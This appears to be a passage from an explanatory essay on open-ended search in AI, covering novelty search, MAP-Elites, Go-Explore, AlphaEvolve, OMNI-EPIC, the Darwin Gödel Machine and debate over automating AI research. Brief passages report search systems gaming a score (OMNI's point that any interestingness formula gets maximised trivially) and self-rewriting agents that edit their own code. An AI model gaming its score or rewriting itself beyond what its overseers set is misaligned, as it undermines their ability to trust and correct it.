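The score itself was sound, since 19 of 20 runs succeeded when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest image and left evolution to set only its five connection strengths. The problem was that selecting for resemblance to a skull gives no reason to keep the skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had picked them because they liked them. Woolley and Stanley point out that a better measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would score such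 ancestors even lower.

Even the successful runs produced networks two to four times larger than the originals, because the search had assembled each picture piece by piece, adding a bit of network wherever it improved the match. Woolley and Stanley think networks made this way would hold back any search that tried to build on them.

The experiment compares two unequal tasks. Picbreeder's users only had to find something interesting, while the algorithm had to find one particular image. If someone had named the skull in advance, the users would almost certainly have missed it too, and Woolley and Stanley say that people who came to the site wanting a specific image were often frustrated. So the experiment shows that selecting for resemblance to a distant target can fail badly, but not that searching without a target would reach it.

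Later work also shows that a target is not always a handicap. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a study that replaced Picbreeder's users with AI models, summarises other researchers' attempts to recreate Picbreeder's images. Evolution towards a single target fails, evolution that also maintains a variety of good candidates does better, and gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure works well. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the error, so it gets far more information from a score than evolution does. But someone still has to choose a structure that can be trained, which is the kind of choice AI researchers make.

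### What the experimenter has to know already

Removing two walls from the hard maze cut novelty search's success rate from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. The robot could now wander into the empty space outside, where every new spot counted as novel but the robot learned nothing about the maze from them. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a similar failure in groups of simulated robots that needed a charging station to survive. Novelty search did badly with a longer description of behaviour that included movement and distance from the station, because many combinations of these were open to explore in which no robots survived. A shorter description tied directly to the task limited the search to relevant behaviours. In another of the study's tasks, though, novelty search worked well with a longer description.

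Lehman and Stanley had anticipated this objection. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each attempt at the enclosed hard maze, so 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They suggested that NEAT kept the search from getting lost among the many possible behaviours by starting with simple networks.

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) gives another explanation. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlate strongly with its final one, so recording them adds little. The correlation is weaker in the medium maze, where novelty search did better with the final position alone than with eight positions. In a simpler task, moving one point to the far corner of a grid, Kistemaker and Whiteson added the positions of irrelevant points to the description.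 With two such points, 21 of 70 runs failed, and with three, 29 failed. High-dimensional descriptions also cause problems for the sparseness formula. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that as the number of dimensions grows, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours often become almost equally distant, which leaves little difference for the formula to measure.

A smaller description of behaviour isn't always better. Kistemaker and Whiteson folded their grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that mirror-image cells, which are equally good places to search from, counted as the same behaviour. This cut the average number of evaluations from about 63,000 to 27,000. Folding the grid along the other diagonal made the space of behaviours just as small, but the goal now counted as the same behaviour as the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. A good description groups together candidates with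 similar prospects. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that working out which candidates those are may be as difficult as solving the problem itself.

This seems to me the most serious objection to using novelty search to avoid objectives, because designing the description takes the knowledge that would otherwise go into designing a good score.

This requirement is weaker than it looks, however. Kistemaker and Whiteson grant that the experimenter has to know only which features of behaviour matter, whereas a good score would also require knowing how they matter.

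Researchers have looked for ways to supply that knowledge with less effort. Lehman and Stanley suggested a minimal criterion, a standard that candidates must meet before their novelty counts. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) proposes a method for deriving descriptions of behaviour and restores the objective as a second score. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of novelty search and has a person guide the process. None of these makes it easy to choose how to describe behaviour in AI research. Two training methods can differ in thousands of ways, and a researcher needs considerable judgment to tell which differences make one of them interestingly new.

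### Hindsight and planned inventions

Finding unpromising ancestors behind a successful invention doesn't show that collecting unpromising things is a good strategy, because the failures may be missing from the record. Histories of the computer, for example, mention the vacuum tube but not the devices that led nowhere. Picbreeder is more informative because it also kept its less successful images; only about one in ten made the top-rated list. The maze experiments avoid the problem altogether because Lehman and Stanley fixed the goal in advance and counted every run.

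Woolley and Stanley respond to the complaint that Picbreeder produced its skull only once. They argue that evolution never produced the same organism twice in different lineages, and that nobody considers this a flaw. They would judge a search by the range of interesting things it finds. That standard is fair when the aim is to find surprises, but it doesn't much help someone who needs one specific result.

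The history of the computer also includes a lot of planning. *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017), from a blog on the history of technology, covers the first three attempts to build a digital electronic computer: the Atanasoff-Berry Computer, the British Colossus and ENIAC. The three groups worked largely independently, but a counter built by the physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams, the first device to use vacuum tubes for digital storage, helped set all three on that path. Wynn-Williams was counting nuclear particles, not trying to build a computer. So the rule in Stanley and Lehman's book holds for the counter, but the last step was deliberate, and having a goal helped the computer builders see how they could use the counter.

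Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for goals one stepping stone away. This is sensible, but it makes their theory hard to test, because any goal that people reach by planning can be called close afterwards. How far the theory applies to AI research depends on how many of the remaining advances are a single step from what already exists. The cycle of scaling up and fixing problems that Favaro and Clark describe consists mostly of such steps, and Stanley and Lehman's theory gives no reason to expect score-driven agents to fail at them.

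Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. Novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to tune that solution. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective produced more exact ones. Later algorithms such as MAP-Elites combine both in a single search.

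## How do quality-diversity methods combine novelty with performance?

In an enclosed maze, a robot that keeps reaching new places eventually reaches the goal. When novelty isn't linked to success in this way, novelty search mostly finds different ways to fail. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, using simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. They wanted creatures that could travel far, but measured novelty by the body's height, mass and number of moving joints. Typical runs of novelty search produced a wide range of bodies, none of which could travel any real distance.

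The obvious remedy is to select for both novelty and distance travelled. In the experiment this produced the best individual creatures, but a typical run still settled on one body plan. Some bodies suit the simulated physics better than others, so a tall, light creature that moves well for its shape loses to a stockier one that moves only moderately well for its shape.

Lehman and Stanley therefore made creatures compete only with similar ones. They scored each creature on its novelty and on how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape it outperformed. A slow creature could get the top performance score if those neighbours were slower. Typical runs kept worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers at the same time. This method, novelty search with local competition, covered the range of bodies as well as novelty search alone did, and it found better creatures of each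 type than the other methods. But its best creature was worse than the best from novelty with global competition, because a population of the same size had to improve many body types at once.

### MAP-Elites step by step

The best-known quality-diversity method is simpler. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user chooses a score and a few descriptors, which are features in which the solutions should differ. For a robot design, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight. The user divides each descriptor's range into intervals, which creates a grid with one cell for, say, tall and light robots. Each cell can hold one solution, called its elite. The search then runs as follows:

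1. Generate some random solutions, measure the score and descriptors of each, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick one of the stored elites at random, giving each the same chance.
3. Copy it and change the copy slightly at random (a mutation).
4. Measure the copy's score and descriptors, which may place it in a different cell from its parent.
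5. If that cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell has an elite, replace it only if the copy scores higher. Then go back to step 2.

If the descriptor is something like energy use, the method can't fill the grid directly, because it has to test each design to find out where the design belongs.

Step 4 lets a good solution of one kind lead to a better solution of another kind. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that recognised patterns on an eight-pixel retina, using a grid that sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for the score, even when judged only by the best network from each run. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites passed through distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune call these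 data preliminary, and the task was deceptive, which favours any method that keeps a variety of candidates.

### A grid for machine-learning ideas

Suppose a team wants a better way to train a small language model. It sorts ideas by the part of the system they change and by the kind of change. The score is the percentage of test questions that the trained model answers correctly. After a few rounds the grid might look like this (the numbers are invented):

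| Part changed | Add something | Remove something | Replace something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 62 | 64 | empty |
| Architecture | 58 | empty | 61 |
| Optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) | empty | 55 | 63 |

Coverage is the share of cells that a run has filled, out of those that it is possible to fill. Here it is six out of nine. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, also use the QD-score, which adds up the scores of all the elites:

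QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the best score found in cell i, or 0 if the cell is empty. For this grid the QD-score is 62 + 64 + 58 + 61 + 55 + 63 = 363.

The algorithm then picks the elite that scored 58, an idea that adds an extra layer to the model, and mutates it by halving the size of the new layer. The mutated version scores 60. It still adds something to the architecture, so it is compared only with its parent and replaces it. The QD-score rises to 363 − 58 + 60 = 365, and coverage stays the same. Hill climbing would have rejected both versions, because the best idea so far scores 64.

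Suppose the next mutation adds something to the optimizer and scores 50. It is the lowest-scoring idea in the grid, but it fills an empty cell, so the QD-score rises to 415 and coverage to seven out of nine. Improving the best idea from 64 to 66, which the team would probably prefer, would have added only 2. The QD-score therefore measures the whole grid and is a poor guide to whether the best idea is improving.

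A search guided by improvements to the grid can leave good regions too early. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023) gives an example from CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites that is guided this way. A candidate that scores 99 replaces an elite that scored 0.3, a gain of 98.7, so the search moves towards it. The next candidate in the same cell scores 100, a gain of only 1, so the search moves away from the best region it has found. The paper's algorithm compares candidates with a threshold that rises only part of the way towards each new score, so the search stays in good regions for longer.

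### When the descriptors don't help

The grid also determines which ideas count as different. For example, removing duplicate documents and removing the hardest documents are both ways of removing training data. If the grid puts them in the same cell for that reason, only the one with the higher score is kept, even if the other would have led to better ideas.

Pugh and his co-authors tested how much the choice of descriptors matters, using simulated robots in three mazes. They wanted robots that took different routes, and described a route by the direction the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its trial. In the two harder mazes, every search that used only this descriptor was worse at finding ways through than a plain search for the goal. Facing new directions doesn't bring a robot closer to the exit, so these searches got stuck in dead ends much as the plain search does. Searches that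 used the robot's final position did better than the plain search, and methods that used both descriptors were consistently among the best at finding good robots for many different routes.

The axes of the machine-learning grid are more like the direction a robot faces than its final position, because a team could fill all nine cells with sensible ideas without getting any closer to a much better model.

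MAP-Elites still hill-climbs within each cell, because it never replaces an elite with a worse candidate. Pugh and his co-authors tried a version that gives each cell a second slot, where a weaker candidate has a 30% chance of being stored. With final position as the descriptor, this version got further than the original in both hard mazes.

### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

A grid of elites is especially useful if circumstances change after the search. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used one to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries nobody had specified. Each gait is defined by 36 numbers that control the joints. The score was walking speed, and the six descriptors were the proportions of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, the grid had 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits in simulation over about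 two weeks on one computer and found about 13,000 elites.

Cully and colleagues then damaged the real robot in four ways, including removing one or two of its legs. Without diagnosing the damage, the robot tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest, measures its speed, and adjusts the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait. This took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The damage had slowed the robot's standard, hand-designed gait from 0.24 metres per second to between 0.03 and 0.05. The replacement gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24.

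Without the map, a standard optimizer searching the 36 numbers directly found no working gait. The results were much the same when Cully and colleagues picked six descriptors at random from a list of 63, so the choice of descriptors mattered less here than in the mazes.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore keeps a similar archive, but of places to explore from. Its best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Earlier methods gave the learning agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests two reasons why this often failed. In detachment, the agent can use up the bonus on the way to a promising place, drift off elsewhere, and then have no incentive to return. In derailment, the random moves the agent makes to explore can prevent it from getting back to a place it has already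 found.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached in a game. It shrinks each frame of the game to a coarse grey image and treats frames that then look the same as one cell. For each cell, it stores the best sequence of moves that led there. It picks a cell, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, and then makes random moves, adding any new cells it reaches to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one, much as in MAP-Elites. Afterwards, a neural network learns from the best routes how to play the game reliably, even with random disturbances.

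Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for the average human. Go-Explore groups similar game states into cells. When they used knowledge of the game to define these cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose about fortyfold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

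Karpathy's agent builds only on its latest successful version of the training program. An agent that used Go-Explore's approach would also keep promising versions that scored worse, and sometimes go back to them. Going back would take little compute, since it only means reloading old code and saved model weights, but each new step from there would still need another training run.

### Inventing the problems too

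In all these experiments, people set the problem. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an algorithm that creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. POET randomly alters existing courses, keeps new ones that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and regularly tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another. For example, a walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. A copy of it learned to stand up on a course with stumps, and after POET moved this copy back to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Without such transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had solved.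 Their best scores were between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 that counts as solving a course, because they learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid falling. This comparison favours POET, since it uses only courses that POET had already solved. People had also fixed the reward and the types of obstacle, so POET could make stumps higher but could not create a new kind of obstacle.

### What people still have to provide

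Quality-diversity methods need descriptors, a score and a quick way to test candidates. The robots in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) learned their own descriptors from data on their behaviour, and found skills similar to those found with hand-made descriptors. In AI research, rough descriptors like those in the example grid are easy to write down, but good ones are as hard to choose as they are for novelty search.

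Some research questions have no score. A new training method can be scored by the model's error on held-out text, but someone who wants to know why a model behaves strangely usually has no measure of how close an explanation is to the truth. MAP-Elites would then have no way to choose between two explanations in the same cell.

Even with a good measure of performance, AI research can't test candidates quickly when each one needs a long training run. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes simulations in which a single graphics card can test about 100,000 candidates per generation. Karpathy's agent runs twelve experiments an hour, and at that rate the 40 million tests used to build the robot's map of gaits would take about 380 years. A team running a hundred experiments a night could make about eleven attempts per cell in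 a nine-cell grid, but only one per cell in a hundred-cell grid.

Two training runs with the same settings can give different results, and MAP-Elites keeps a lucky result until something beats it. The usual solution, according to Flageat and colleagues, is to test each candidate several times and average the results, which multiplies the compute needed. Training smaller models for less time reduces the compute per test, but it favours ideas that work best in small, short runs.

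Another option is to waste fewer evaluations. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) proposes a version of MAP-Elites that needs fewer of them. It relies on the idea that good solutions of different kinds have a lot in common. A search can also replace random mutations with educated guesses. AlphaEvolve, for example, has a language model write the changes.

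## What do language models add to open-ended search?

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. For a long time this limited genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computing that evolves programs, because most tests went to candidates that had no chance of working. A language model trained on code can propose the kind of change a programmer might try. It can also judge which candidates are interestingly new, a decision that earlier methods left to a formula or to people.

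### Changes a programmer might make

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a model trained on edits from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with the programmer's short note about its purpose. Given a program and a note, the model writes a plausible edit. They first planted up to five bugs in a small function and counted how often a single edit fixed them all. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, but the model could fix all five at once. Hill climbing couldn't fix the function one bug at a time, because fixing only some of the bugs doesn't make it correct.

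Lehman and colleagues then used the language model to make the mutations in MAP-Elites. The candidates were Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots built from weights and springs. The score was the distance a robot travelled, and the grid sorted robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 cells. Each run began with one crude handwritten program and tested about a million edited versions. Most starting programs led to robots in nearly every cell, although the model's training data had included no such robots. The search improved greatly after the researchers trained the model further on the edits that had been accepted into the grid. They chose the score and the descriptors, and the system could change neither.

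Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied a similar method to mathematics in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) says it was the first to show that language models can help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines to raise a single user-supplied score. It needed millions of model outputs, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

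AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs only thousands of model outputs and can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. This makes evolutionary search much more practical for AI research, where each test may be a training run. AlphaEvolve also improves with better models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

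### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as research papers.
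3. Have a language model write an edit to the parent. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. Apply the edit to create a new program.
5. Run the new program and score it, starting with easy tests to drop weak candidates early.
6. Store promising programs in the database, which combines ideas from MAP-Elites with the older practice of evolving several separate populations.

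The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices using complex numbers. It takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers, compared with 64 for the method taught in school. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice, on blocks and then within them, handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer multiplications that worked for ordinary numbers and could be reused on larger matrices.

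The saving grows with matrix size because a large matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split again. For matrices with 4ᵏ rows, the number of multiplications falls from 49ᵏ to 48ᵏ. With 1,024 rows (k = 5), that is about 255 million instead of 282 million, or 10% fewer.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than evolving the method directly. It started from a standard search program based on gradient descent. It scored each program by the smallest number of multiplications the program found and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The improved program came from 15 mutations, which made changes such as adding random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values.

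Later work has extended the result. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations that works without complex numbers, in any number system that allows division by 2. It does not claim a measured speedup. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) addresses the related problem of how quickly the number of operations grows as matrices become very large. Other groups have built similar open-source systems. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

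AlphaEvolve can't change its objective. Novikov and colleagues say that humans define "what" and the system works out "how". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months on the "what", discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They kept revising the objective as they saw what the search produced, so some of the exploration happened outside the system.

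### A model as the judge

An agent that learns by trial and error can always find another task to practise. It could lay out cutlery in slightly different patterns forever, learning a little each time. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that every formula for picking out the interesting tasks eventually fails, because a search that maximizes the formula finds trivial ways to score well. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. They propose asking a language model instead, since it is trained on text where people say what they find interesting or boring.

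The OMNI paper tests its method in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It treats 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and adds 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. One way to choose which tasks to practise is by learning progress, favouring those on which the agent's success rate is changing. OMNI also uses GPT-3 to judge which tasks are interesting, and cuts the chance of practising the others to a thousandth of what it was. The table shows the median over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

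| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible ones | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3 did almost as well as a judge that knew the right answers. But the boring tasks were mostly copies of interesting ones with a different number, so the experiment shows that a model can recognise near-duplicates. Further tests with reworded or combined tasks gave similar results. None of these tests required the model to recognise a strange idea that would prove useful later.

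The same idea works for deciding where to explore from. Intelligent Go-Explore, a 2024 successor to Go-Explore, uses GPT-4 to judge which saved situations look promising, whereas the original used hand-written rules. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, it won 22 of 25 rounds of a coin-collecting text game, and the comparison methods won none.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to invent both tasks and the simulated worlds they take place in. The system keeps an archive of tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed to learn. The language model takes a group of similar tasks from the archive, proposes a new one, and writes the code for its world and reward. A second model compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise a robot trains on it, usually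 starting from the skills of a robot that has learned a similar task. If the robot fails, the system can make the task easier and try again.

In one run, robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system created a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross it. A longer run started from three tasks and went on to generate ball games, deliveries and rescues, but it skipped the training and assumed success.

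Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one without an archive and one without a judge. The full system's tasks covered significantly more of a map based on the meaning of their descriptions and code, so both parts contributed to variety. The full system also scored higher on a measure of progress, the number of interesting tasks the robots learn. That result is weaker evidence, because a language model decides which tasks count as interesting, and the system without a judge was not designed to satisfy one.

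OMNI-EPIC chooses its own goals by writing each task and its reward. But the researchers supplied the physics simulator and the instruction to find learnable and interesting tasks, and the system can't change that instruction. Faldor and colleagues searched online and did not find the same tasks, but they can't rule out that the tasks resemble the language model's training data.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

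OMNI-EPIC improves its robots but not the code that generates their tasks. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, though every agent has some chance. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet during these rewrites, never changes. Over 80 rounds,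 the agents gained finer editing tools and began making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions for comparison. In SWE-bench, agents fix problems in real software, and in Polyglot, they solve exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
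| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without the archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline because it has to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. The greedy version, which is closer to hill climbing, got about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third is the better estimate of what open-ended exploration added. On Polyglot, the gap between the greedy version and the full system is only four tasks out of 50, although three runs of the full system gave similar scores (40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points). Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent also scored below their parents, and a greedy search would not have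 built on them.

Zhang and colleagues set the objective, the benchmark score, and the system could not change it or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Its successors have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents (2026) also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls it fully open-ended for that reason. This is a loose use of the term, since a system can rewrite how it improves and still work towards a score that someone else chose. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" self-improvement for systems that change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed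 outside standard.

### From an idea to a paper

Sakana AI worked with the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia to build The AI Scientist, a system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the 2024 version, which produced papers for about $15 each and used an automated reviewer to judge them by the guidelines of a standard machine-learning conference.

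The 2026 *Nature* paper on the system describes two modes. In the template mode, people supply a small working program, and the system looks for ideas that modify it. In the open-ended mode, the system starts from a broad topic, writes its own code and explores by tree search. Each version of an experiment is a branch, which the system can repair, extend or drop in favour of another. The branches work much like an archive, but only within one project. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an archive of findings that later projects could build on is still something for the future.

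The team submitted three manuscripts from the open-ended mode to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed the first round of peer review. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have produced about two acceptances. The result shows that the system can write a paper that reviewers find acceptable, but it is little evidence that the system can find something important, and it doesn't establish how new the system's ideas are. People chose the broad topic and the standard for a publishable paper, and the system could change neither, but it chose its own question within the topic.

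### The case against a judge trained on human writing

A model that has learned what people find interesting may reward whatever already looks interesting. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford argued in Science News in 2024 that Intelligent Go-Explore and OMNI-EPIC were not truly open-ended, because their models had learned from human data and then stopped learning. Julian Togelius of New York University called language models "super normie" because they are roughly an average of everything on the internet.

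This problem is more serious for judging than for proposing, because a poor proposal wastes one test, while a poor judgment can remove a stepping stone without anyone finding out. OMNI-EPIC discards tasks that its judge rates as uninteresting before any robot has tried them. A judge selecting interesting images might well have discarded the crescent and the dish that led to Picbreeder's skull.

The reply is that the search is only possible with human knowledge. Tim Rocktäschel told Science News that a search space that used to be prohibitively large "suddenly becomes manageable". The experiments support this, since random mutation never fixed five bugs at once and random practice taught the Crafter agent 4 tasks out of 105. Togelius adds that a tendency towards the ordinary may even help, by producing things that are "novel but not too novel".

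Both arguments can be right because they concern different candidates. The evidence that human knowledge helps comes from cases where most of the alternatives were broken, impossible or repetitive, and a model is good at rejecting those. The doubt is about the rare candidate that looks dull or wrong to nearly everyone but leads to later discoveries. None of these experiments tested whether a model would keep such a candidate.

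Jeff Clune, a co-author of OMNI-EPIC, hopes that a growing archive will move such a system away from its human origins. Lehman and colleagues' work with robots is some evidence for this, since the model got better at an unfamiliar domain by training on the search's own discoveries. But that search could use the distance each robot travelled to identify good discoveries, and a judge of interestingness has no such outside check. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect that any judge will go wrong once a system optimizes against it, and suggest correcting it regularly with human feedback, which would keep it reliable by tying it more closely to human taste.

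Human researchers also learn their taste from what others have written, so the doubt applies to them too. But they disagree, and a field can pursue an idea that most of its members find dull. Picbreeder had hundreds of users with different tastes, while a thousand copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. One remedy is to let the judge decide how much effort a candidate gets but never reject it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its scores. This requires extra tests, and how many are worth running depends on how reliably models judge novelty.

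## Can AI research be automated by improving measured scores alone?

A search needs a way to judge novelty only if raising a score isn't enough, and AI research has unusually good scores. A computer can check whether a model's error has fallen or a program runs faster, often within minutes. If agents could do all of AI research by improving such numbers, automating it wouldn't require open-ended exploration, even if evolution and invention have depended on it.

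### Small gains add up

One of the most useful numbers is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

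OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. These figures don't separate the effects of better ideas, better data, more compute and AI agents, but the loss shows no sign of levelling off.

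Kaplan also writes that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (quoted by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If most algorithmic progress consists of small, measurable gains, a hill climber like Karpathy's agent could produce it.

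Small gains compound quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent runs a hundred experiments a night, and five of them each cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by 1%. After sixty nights it has kept 300 changes, and reaching that loss takes about a twentieth of the compute, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

There is some evidence that real gains add up in this way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected an openly published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Adding the separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

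Hill climbing works best when gains are independent like this. If a change helps by about the same amount whatever else has changed, an agent can collect improvements one at a time and in any order. Patel and Han also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and seeing how the model performs.

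Patel and Han compared whole recipes with whole datasets. Their result suggests that one team could have improved the data while another improved the recipe. It doesn't show that the parts of a recipe are independent of each other, and a hill climber would have had to assemble the recipe part by part.

### Problems nobody is measuring yet

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan helped to run the test of agents on two unpublished papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they accept that agents are good at tasks with a clear measure of success. Companies already use agents to make existing AI systems faster and cheaper, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify. They don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

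Part of their reason is that some obstacles become visible only when they start to hold up progress. Their example is reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically checked practice tasks that models now train on. Nobody knew how much the quality of these environments mattered until they proved useful for models that spend more computation on each answer. Before that, nobody would have set an agent to improve them, because a score can guide research only after someone has decided that what it measures matters.

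Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They say it is still unclear whether self-improving AI requires open-ended research.

Research could continue if people kept supplying new scores for agents to improve, but by Amdahl's law the people would limit its speed. If people took as long to notice each new obstacle and find a way to measure it as agents took to improve the resulting score as far as they could, making the agents infinitely fast would only double the pace.

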